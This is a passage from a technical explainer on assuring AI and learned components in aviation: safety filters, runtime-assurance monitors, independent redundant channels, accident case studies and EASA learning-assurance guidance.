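Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment on the aircraft. Taiwan's older F-16s had analogue flight controls, and adapting the system to them has taken years. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), published after one of these aircraft crashed into the sea, quotes the defence minister as expecting installation to start at the end of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. A former instructor pilot cautioned in the same article that the system might not have prevented the crash, since it takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer has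 failed.

### Adjusting commands instead of replacing them

Auto GCAS and Simplex both switch from one source of commands to another. Switching is easy to analyse because only one controller acts at a time. It suits an emergency like the dive, where the pilot can no longer contribute anything useful, but it works less well for an aircraft that has to fight or manoeuvre close to a limit. The aircraft may jerk at each takeover. If the AI pilot heads straight back to the limit whenever it regains control, the system will switch back and forth, which engineers call chattering. A separate, stricter condition for returning control reduces this.

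A safety filter works continuously, changing each command from the human or AI pilot only as much as safety requires. Far from any limit, it changes almost nothing. Many filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the requested one. Singletary and colleagues describe a method called Guardrails that needs less computation because it mixes the requested command with a backup command.

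Filters rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the aircraft never leaves once it is inside. The states with height above zero don't form one, because an aircraft 100 m up in the 30-degree dive is still above the ground but will hit it even with a 5 g pull-up. A useful safe set must contain only states from which some available control keeps the aircraft inside the set indefinitely.

Finding the largest such set means solving equations that become unmanageable for a system with many variables. Guardrails avoids this with a backup-trajectory test. The computer takes the present state, simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed number of seconds, and calculates a margin:

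```
margin = the smaller of
           · the smallest distance to any limit along the simulated path
           · how far inside a known safe condition the path ends
```

If the margin is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape by flying the backup manoeuvre. In the dive, level flight could serve as the known safe condition, since the aircraft can stay in it without approaching the ground. If the path ends safely in level flight, the margin is the current height minus 187 m. Such a margin is a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A controller uses it to keep the aircraft inside that set.

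Guardrails then blends the two commands:

```
command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command
λ       = e^(−β × margin)         (λ = 1 if the margin is zero or less)
```

The designers choose β, which determines how close to the limit the backup begins to matter. Suppose that β is 0.02 per metre, the AI pilot requests 1 g, and the backup is a 5 g pull-up:

| Height in the 30° dive | Margin | λ | Load commanded |
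|---|---|---|---|
| 487 m | 300 m | 0.002 | 1.0 g |
| 287 m | 100 m | 0.14 | 1.5 g |
| 222 m | 35 m | 0.50 | 3.0 g |
| 187 m | 0 m | 1 | 5.0 g |

Each row assumes the aircraft is still in the original dive. In practice, the gentle pull at 287 m would already have made the dive shallower and increased the margin, so the full 5 g might never be needed.

An equal mix of a dangerous command and a safe one isn't necessarily safe. The guarantee depends on the boundary of the set, where λ equals 1 and only the backup acts. The set is constructed so that the backup keeps the aircraft inside it, and the aircraft therefore can't cross the boundary. This proof assumes an exact model and continuous adjustment of the command. In practice, the aircraft deviates from its model and the computer works in steps, so designers still need a reserve of height or distance.

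### Guardrails in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under AI control. They report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024 and believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew every test and was told to try to break the limits.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without changing height. In a level turn, the pilot feels a load, in g, of 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank produces 2 g and a 75-degree bank produces 3.9 g. In the test that combined all the limits, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, with the load limit set at 4 g.

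In the height test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and pushed against the upper limit, then the lower one, and the aircraft stayed within both. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly to zero when he turned away from the upper limit. Pushing against the lower limit made the aircraft bob up and down as control passed between pilot and backup. More aggressive blending would reduce the bobbing but also take more control from the pilot.

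In another test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while Guardrails held the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited only the command and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes and describe the overshoots as minor violations. ASTM defines crossing a predefined bound as a system failure, so a design for regular use would have to set its command limit lower or model the controls better.

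The pilot tried to break the limits, which made this a demanding test of the blending. But the system did not supervise an AI pilot in these flights, and software can issue commands faster and in stranger sequences than a human pilot can. The lower limit was also far above the ground, so an error of 50 feet would have done no harm.

The model leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing. Guardrails didn't control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. This matters most near the ground, because a slow aircraft can't pull 5 g, so a backup trajectory calculated at constant speed would show a recovery that the aircraft can't fly. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting pitch and the angle at which the wing meets the air. Singletary also heads a company that sells this kind of safety technology, which is a reason to want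 independent tests.

### Proving that the handover is safe

Flight tests sample a few encounters with a limit, while a mathematical proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for Simplex with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their work at NASA models the aircraft's continuous motion together with the separate moments at which the monitor checks it. A designer who wants to apply the rule must prove three things:

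1. At the start, the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the complex function in control holds or the backup could take over safely.
2. While the complex function is in control, the aircraft remains safe between checks, and whenever the monitor's condition stops holding, the aircraft is in a state that the backup can handle.
3. From any such state, the backup keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

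Most of the difficulty is in the second item. The proof treats the complex function as a black box, so the designer must assume that it does the worst thing possible until the next check. This is feasible only if something, such as a maximum speed, limits how bad that can be.

In one of the examples, a delivery drone meets another aircraft head-on between tall buildings, and the backup moves the drone sideways until the two can pass. Suppose they must stay 50 m apart, each flies at up to 20 m/s, the drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. Moving 50 m sideways takes 5 seconds, during which the gap can shrink by up to 200 m. It can shrink by another 20 m between checks. The backup must therefore take over while they are still 50 + 200 + 20 = 270 m apart.

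In another example, where one drone follows another, the team could prove the safety claim only after limiting the time between checks. An engineer running simulations might have missed this requirement, because a slow monitor fails only when the danger develops just after a check.

Slagel and colleagues say they don't address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system. If the oncoming aircraft flies at 30 m/s, or a sensor reports it 40 m too far away, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. The designer still needs evidence that the speed limit, the sensor accuracy and the time between checks hold in operation.

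### A taxiing network with planted faults

Monitoring can be harder when the learned component interprets images. Collins Aerospace tested runtime assurance on a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

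Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance by other means:

- The preferred monitor uses GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it can also correct the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It serves when both of the others are unavailable, starting from the last good estimate that one of them produced.

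The system uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence in its estimate, and it can command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. An aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard, even though stopping is an obvious recovery on the ground. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping.

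To imitate dangerous behaviour, the team trained the network only on morning images and then had it steer at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again when a network trained on afternoon images had to steer at noon. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety when the network has defects. However, a few planted defects can't show how often the monitors would miss others, particularly as the engineers knew what kind of fault to expect.

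Collins later applied the approach to aircraft collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft on which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around an intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted where both plans would lead and chose between them, and the trials included an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found a case in which the aircraft didn't turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Runtime assurance is meant to handle such unexpected behaviour, but it is better to find and correct the fault beforehand, because each intervention depends on both the monitor and the backup working.

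Cofer also asks whether designers can always make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the network. In taxiing they could, because GPS measures the relevant distance without interpreting an image. During a landing that relies on a camera alone, such a measurement may not be available. For this case, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes checking whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. The network estimates the positions of several features in the image and the uncertainty of each estimate. The monitor then tests whether the estimates agree, using a method that GPS receivers apply to redundant measurements. This would expose one badly placed runway corner, because it would disagree with the others. But if the network mistook a taxiway for the runway and placed all of its corners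 consistently, the check could pass.

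## How much does a second, independent channel lower the risk?

The landing check can accept a taxiway as a runway because it checks the network against the network's own estimates. A second channel with its own sensors, computer and software is meant to catch what the first one misses. How much it lowers the risk depends on how often both channels fail together.

### The tempting calculation

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an approaching hillside. Multiplying gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one joint failure in a million demands. The general formula is slightly different:

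```
P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)
```

If channels A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million only if A's failure doesn't make B's more likely. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because a low sun dazzles the cameras, and that each channel fails on a random tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But A fails only on hard demands, so when A fails, B fails with probability 1/10. Both fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

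A common-cause failure can have an even larger effect. Suppose the channels are otherwise independent, but a frozen height reading defeats both of them once in 100,000 demands:

| Design | Separate failures coincide | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with each channel ten times better | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
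| The original design with a third channel | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The original design with the shared cause ten times rarer | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Better channels or a third channel reduce the total by about 9%. Work on the shared height reading reduces it by more than 80%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Hardware channels often fail separately because parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming, discussed earlier, is meant to solve this by voting between separately written versions.

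In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been run on several million tests.

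The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably not have failed on the same test even once.

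Some programmers had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, about half the faults involved two or more programs.

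Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small for the programs to differ much. They also pointed to a six-program experiment at UCLA in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs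 developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, warns that the success of duplicated hardware doesn't carry over directly to software.

The reply is convincing on independence, though the critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code differ from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and never claimed that extra versions are useless. Their reply put the average failure rate of three programs voting together at 0.004%, about one-seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%.

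An engineer therefore can't multiply the failure rates and has no general figure to use instead. Testing can't supply one at very low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. The question is becoming practical again because language models have made additional versions cheap to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them. Two programs generated by the same model may well share errors, as some of the students' programs did because the students misunderstood the same geometry.

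### A second channel that may be perfect

Pairing a complex channel with a very simple one eases the difficulty. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed this idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it faultless. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel can shut down the reactor.

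Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would always save it.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
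3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design. Knowing about it doesn't change the probability that A fails on this particular demand, so the probability of system failure is at most pA × pB.

The third step isn't valid for two ordinary channels, because both may fail on the same hard demands. Hard demands don't matter here, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

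The result holds only if B can make the system safe by itself and shares very little machinery with A. Perfection is judged against the real danger, so a flawless proof that B meets a mistaken specification isn't enough. If B fails a single test during its final assessment, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace it.

Assessors don't know pA or pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor has reason to worry about B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts, along with ordinary common causes, into a separate term C, and assume that the whole system fails if the doubts turn out to be justified:

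```
P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

C = 10⁻⁵,  pA = 10⁻³,  pB = 10⁻²
10⁻⁵ + about 10⁻⁵ = about 2 × 10⁻⁵
```

If both pA and pB improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸ but the total remains just above 10⁻⁵. Recommended practice for British civil nuclear systems is to claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so C limits how low a total anyone can claim.

The least certain number is pB, a degree of belief that Littlewood and Rushby admit nobody has experience in assessing. The best evidence would be a very simple design together with a machine-checked proof, such as the one Slagel and colleagues produced for the handover between an AI controller and its backup. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

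The argument does not depend on how developers built channel A, so A could be a learned component. But someone must estimate how often it fails in real use. If nobody can, the only safe value for pA is 1, and the claim can be no stronger than the confidence in B. A large neural network could hardly serve as B, because nobody can show that it is free of dangerous faults.

### Silent monitors and harmful interventions

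A reactor has a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a monitored system separately, in which one channel does all the work and the other only raises an alarm. The monitor may stay silent when it should act, or act when it should stay silent:

```
missed dangers per hour         ≤ M₁ + F × P₁
harmful interventions per hour  ≤ M₂ + W × P₂
```

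F is the rate at which the complex function creates a danger, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it intervene wrongly, and W is how often it would do so with that fault. M₁ and M₂ cover whatever the two channels share, such as a sensor.

If an AI pilot would fly towards the ground once in 1,000 hours and P₁ is 10⁻³, the monitor reduces the rate of missed dangers to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, plus M₁. The formula leaves out failures of the recovery function. The AI pilot does not contribute to the second line, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm. If a false alarm could be disastrous, Littlewood and Rushby would want P₂ to be around 10⁻⁶, unless testing also shows that W is small. Showing that W is at most 10⁻³ per hour takes about 3,000 hours without a wrongful intervention,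 according to the formula for clean test records.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate both kinds of failure with airliners. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 on its way to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer was giving correct commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier.

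The opposite happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect, so even a pB of zero would not have helped.

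### Ariane 5: two copies of one mistake

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), records that the two units had identical hardware and software.

The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function, which aligned the unit before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, though it no longer served a purpose. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the software reported an error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any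 such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

With this fault, once the first unit had failed, the second was practically certain to fail too. The duplication did protect against random hardware failure, the only kind the designers had planned for. The inquiry board observed that the shutdown rule switched off two units that were still healthy.

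A second team writing different software might have avoided the overflow, but it would have lacked the trajectory data too, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Lions's board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible, switching off functions that the flight doesn't need, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

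### Qantas 72: three sensors and one rule for combining them

Qantas flight 72 had the separate sensor units that designers usually recommend. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the aircraft sharply down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

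The important spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The faulty unit had probably labelled one quantity's value as another quantity, and it sent the result as valid data. The flight-control computers normally compared the readings from all three units, then averaged those from the first two. If one of those two deviated strongly, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against single spikes, but not against spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

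The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. The weakness was in the rule for combining the readings, which all the sensors depended on. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no differently designed backup, so the accident isn't evidence against diverse software, but it shows how sensor processing can become a single point of failure.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the weakness in the rule, which Airbus has since redesigned. ATSB found only this one case in over 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and judged that rate to be within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition. With one failure on record, however, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the flight hours alone don't prove that the design met the limit.

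### Rules for a second channel

These cases suggest that designers should begin by listing what the channels share. For the combat aircraft, the list might look like this:

| Shared element | How it could defeat both channels | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A wrong height misleads the AI pilot and the monitor | Give the monitor a height source that works on a different principle |
| Computer | A crash or power loss stops both | Use separate processors, memory and power supplies |
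| Data | The AI pilot trained on the same faulty terrain map that the monitor uses | Take the monitor's map from another source and check it against surveys |
| Development team | Both channels embody the same misunderstanding | Use separate teams and tools, and have a third group review the common requirements |

Full separation is seldom feasible. Additional sensors add weight, and both teams need to know about the same hazards. Whatever remains shared should be included in C or M, with a number that someone is prepared to defend. Designers must also examine any part they add to combine the channels, because the redundancy on Qantas 72 failed there. A human reviewer who sees only the model's own output is not an independent channel.

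Developers also need to test the monitor for harmful interventions as well as missed dangers. For the ground-collision monitor, this means feeding it repeated false spikes at awkward intervals, frozen readings, and data from real but extreme manoeuvres of the kind that looked implausible on Flight 903.

The same trade-off affects card payments. If a bank adds a second fraud check and lets either check decline a payment, less fraud gets through but false declines increase. In the earlier example of a bank that turns away 10,000 customers a day, a second check with the same error rate could raise that to as many as 20,000. Requiring both checks to agree would reduce false declines, but any fraud that either check missed would then go through.

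## What must be shown about the learned component itself?

The formulas for two-channel and monitored systems both need a figure for how often the complex function fails, so developers still need evidence about the learned component itself. Civil aviation calls producing this evidence learning assurance. Developers follow planned steps to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements on inputs outside its training data. Much of this work is keeping records, which are an imperfect substitute for tracing requirements to lines of code, since a trained model's behaviour can't be traced that way.

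### A landing aid, step by step

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes the steps. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The paper isn't binding, but it gives applicants early notice of what EASA expects.

One of its examples is Daedalean's visual landing system for light aircraft. The system uses a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor and finds hard-surface runways in daylight and clear weather. The pilot selects a runway, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path, much as a radio landing system would. EASA used such examples to test whether its objectives were practical, so including a system doesn't mean EASA approved it.

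For an aid of this kind, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Work on the landing aid | Record it must leave |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide that the aid shows deviations to a pilot and doesn't command the autopilot | Concept of operations; individually identified requirements, including those for safety |
| Operational domain | Set ranges for distance, approach angle, light and weather, and for camera blur and contrast | List of parameters and ranges, traced to the domain of the whole system and reviewed by experts |
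| Data requirements | Decide how precisely labels must mark the runway corners and which conditions the images must cover | Data quality requirements for training, validation and test images |
| Collection and labelling | Photograph approaches, mark the corners, check the marks | Data sets traceable to the original images, with every alteration reproducible |
| Training | Choose a type of network, train it, compare candidates | Description of the model and training environment; training curves; validation results |
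| Independent test | Run the chosen network on images kept out of training | Test results, which also go to the safety assessment |
| Robustness | Add sensor noise, snow, fog, unfamiliar scenes and deliberately misleading images | Test cases and results across the domain, including its edges |
| Target hardware | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and test it again there | List of conversions; comparison with the original network; results of the repeated tests |

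The network's domain can be narrower than that of the system around it. The landing system might have to operate in haze, for example, even though the network meets its requirements only in clear air. The system then needs some way to recognise haze and withdraw the network's guidance. The permitted range of one parameter may also depend on another. An aircraft might be allowed further off the centreline, for instance, when it is further from the runway.

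Labels need particular care because a consistent mistake in them can pass every later check. Suppose a runway's landing threshold is 150 m beyond the start of the tarmac, but the people labelling the images mark the near corners at the tarmac's edge. The network would learn the wrong position, and the test would not reveal the error because its labels contain the same mistake. On a 3-degree glide path, the guidance would bring the aircraft over the threshold about 8 m too low.

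Developers divide the images into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, compare candidate networks on the validation set, and keep the test set for the end. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. This alone is a weak safeguard for video, because consecutive frames may be almost identical. Keeping every image of a given airport in the same set would be stricter. If the test exposes a weakness and the team retrains the network to correct it, the old test set may no longer be independent, and the team may have to collect another.

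The last step exists because the network aboard the aircraft isn't quite the one that the team trained. Engineers remove parts needed only for training, and they may change how the computer stores numbers. EASA asks them to set tolerances for any differences in advance. It considers existing hardware guidance insufficient for graphics processors, whose internal timing can vary in ways that the guidance doesn't address. It also refuses, for now, any model that continues to learn in service. (Retraining a model on the ground and approving it again is a separate matter.)

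### How far do test results carry over to service?

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound. This is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on how much worse the model will perform in service than in development. One well-known version is:

```
gap < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N = number of training images
d = VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is
δ = accepted probability that the bound fails
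```

For a fairly small network with d = 10,000, a million training images and δ = 0.05, the gap is below 0.23, so a network that is wrong on 1% of its training images could be wrong on as many as 24% in service. Lowering this bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA concedes that for large networks such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

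Developers can instead calculate a bound from the test set alone, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But these images must be labelled, and the team can't use them for training.

Both calculations assume that images in service come from the same mixture of conditions as those in development. One percentage point is also very coarse compared with the 10⁻⁵ per flight hour that aviation permits for a major failure condition. Such a bound can support a claim about average accuracy, but a safety assessment needs a much stronger bound.

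### What a landing network achieved

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, which proposed the consistency check for runway corners described earlier, also measured how accurately networks locate those corners. The Stanford University and Airbus team used LARD, a public collection of runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image to a 224-by-224-pixel square containing the runway. They then used three standard networks to locate the runway's four corners, first with a conventional output stage and then with one that produces a heat map for each corner and takes the map's weighted average position.

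| Network | Mean error, conventional output | Mean error, heat-map output |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

The distance that a one-pixel error represents depends on the error's direction. If a camera image is 3,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, one pixel at a distance of 3 km spans about 1 m across the runway but about 20 m along it, because a camera on a 3-degree approach views the surface at a very shallow angle.

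The network also estimates the uncertainty of each position as a standard deviation, typically about one pixel. These estimates are well calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as the estimates imply. For normally distributed errors, about 95% should fall within two standard deviations. The team found the estimates well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and suggested increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

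A 20% correction has a minor effect near the middle of the curve and a larger one further out. If the true spread is 1.2 times the stated one, errors beyond two stated standard deviations occur in about 10% of cases instead of 5%. An error that should occur once in a million cases would occur about 46 times in a million. The validation images provide about 10,000 coordinates, far too few to check the curve that far out.

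To test the consistency check, the team shifted the predicted far end of the runway by 184 m. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones, as it should, because no camera position could make a runway of the known shape look that way. The check becomes less effective as the errors at different corners become more alike, and it can't detect perfectly correlated errors.

These are good results for a research prototype, but they don't amount to EASA's independent test. The team reports performance on validation images and mentions no separate test set. It also gives two descriptions of how it split the data, one with the numbers above and the other as a random 80/20 split of the training images. The images are cropped on the assumption that another function has already found the runway. The team calls for further studies on real-world images.

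### Missing conditions and rare cases

Everything so far depends on a description of the operational domain, and one objection is that nobody can write a complete one. EASA accepts part of this, saying it is impossible to list every background an image might contain. It suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the images in each. With 10 bands of distance, 5 of sideways offset, 5 of approach angle, 6 times of day, 4 levels of visibility and 2 types of surface, the landing aid would have 12,000 cells. There are too few LARD training images to put even one in each. Adding three more parameters with three values each would raise the number of cells to 324,000.

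Rare cases cause trouble even in a well-described domain. Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in one landing in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example. If the network failed in half of such landings, its average error rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. But for flights of about an hour, one failure in 20,000 landings is five times the rate permitted for a major failure condition.

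Developers can restrict the aid to conditions for which they have evidence, and a pilot who can see the runway can do without it elsewhere. This works only if a person or system detects when the aircraft leaves those conditions, so EASA asks for monitoring of the domain and detection of unfamiliar inputs. One method trains a separate function to assign high probability to familiar images and low probability to unfamiliar ones. This needs no labels, but the function is itself a statistical component, and its developers must guess what unfamiliar images will look like.

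They can also collect rare cases deliberately or create synthetic ones. This helps training, but a test set full of wet runways at sunset no longer reflects ordinary use, so its average score is a poor estimate of performance there. The team would have to report results for each condition separately and weight them by how often each occurs when combining them. EASA accepts synthetic images as a supplement but ideally wants the test set to come from real data. It also says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case.

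The replies are strongest for known conditions that are hard to photograph. A condition that nobody has thought of appears in neither the list nor the collection, so the only protection against it is a monitor that doesn't depend on that list, such as one that measures height directly.

### What a proof about a network covers

The small ground-warning network described earlier shows how a mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs. Each of its two units is either at zero or active, which gives four cases, and in each case the network is a linear formula. With both units active, the score is 0.61v − 1.04h + 1.3. A solver checks whether this score can be zero or less while v is greater than h, meaning the aircraft is less than ten seconds from the ground. It can, for example at v = 6 and h = 5, the 60 m/s dive that the network missed. If the solver had found no such example in any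 of the four cases, the network would have been proved correct.

In the worst case, the number of cases to check doubles with each added unit. Researchers have therefore concentrated on small networks, especially those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises left or right turns. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* explains, even a much reduced table exceeds 2 gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Small networks trained to reproduce the table would fit in that memory.

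Reluplex, the first solver of its kind for deep neural networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, each concerning the advice a network gives over a range of situations. EASA considers such formal methods promising for robustness but currently limited to local evaluations. For the landing aid, a local proof might show that no slight change in the brightness of one image can move the estimated position of a runway corner by more than two pixels, but the proof would not apply to other images.

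An aircraft can also collide even though its network satisfies a proven property. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on from 3 km apart, each flying at 150 m/s, and a solver has proved that the network always advises a turn in this situation. The network could satisfy this property at every step and still alternate between left and right every second. At a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the aircraft would be only about 40 m to one side when the two meet ten seconds later, whereas a steady left turn would have moved it about 380 m.

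A closed-loop analysis includes the aircraft's motion and the new advice that follows from it. Bak and Tran used one in a 2022 paper, *Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe*, which *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* cites. They worked backwards from unsafe states, with positions and other quantities rounded to a grid, to find out whether the advice could lead there. Their finding that the compressed network is unsafe doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which concerned single outputs. It also doesn't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because they analysed a compressed early prototype.

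Even a closed-loop proof applies to a real aircraft only if its assumptions hold, as with the proof of the handover to a backup controller. Here the assumptions concern the sensors, the response to the advice and the behaviour of the other aircraft.

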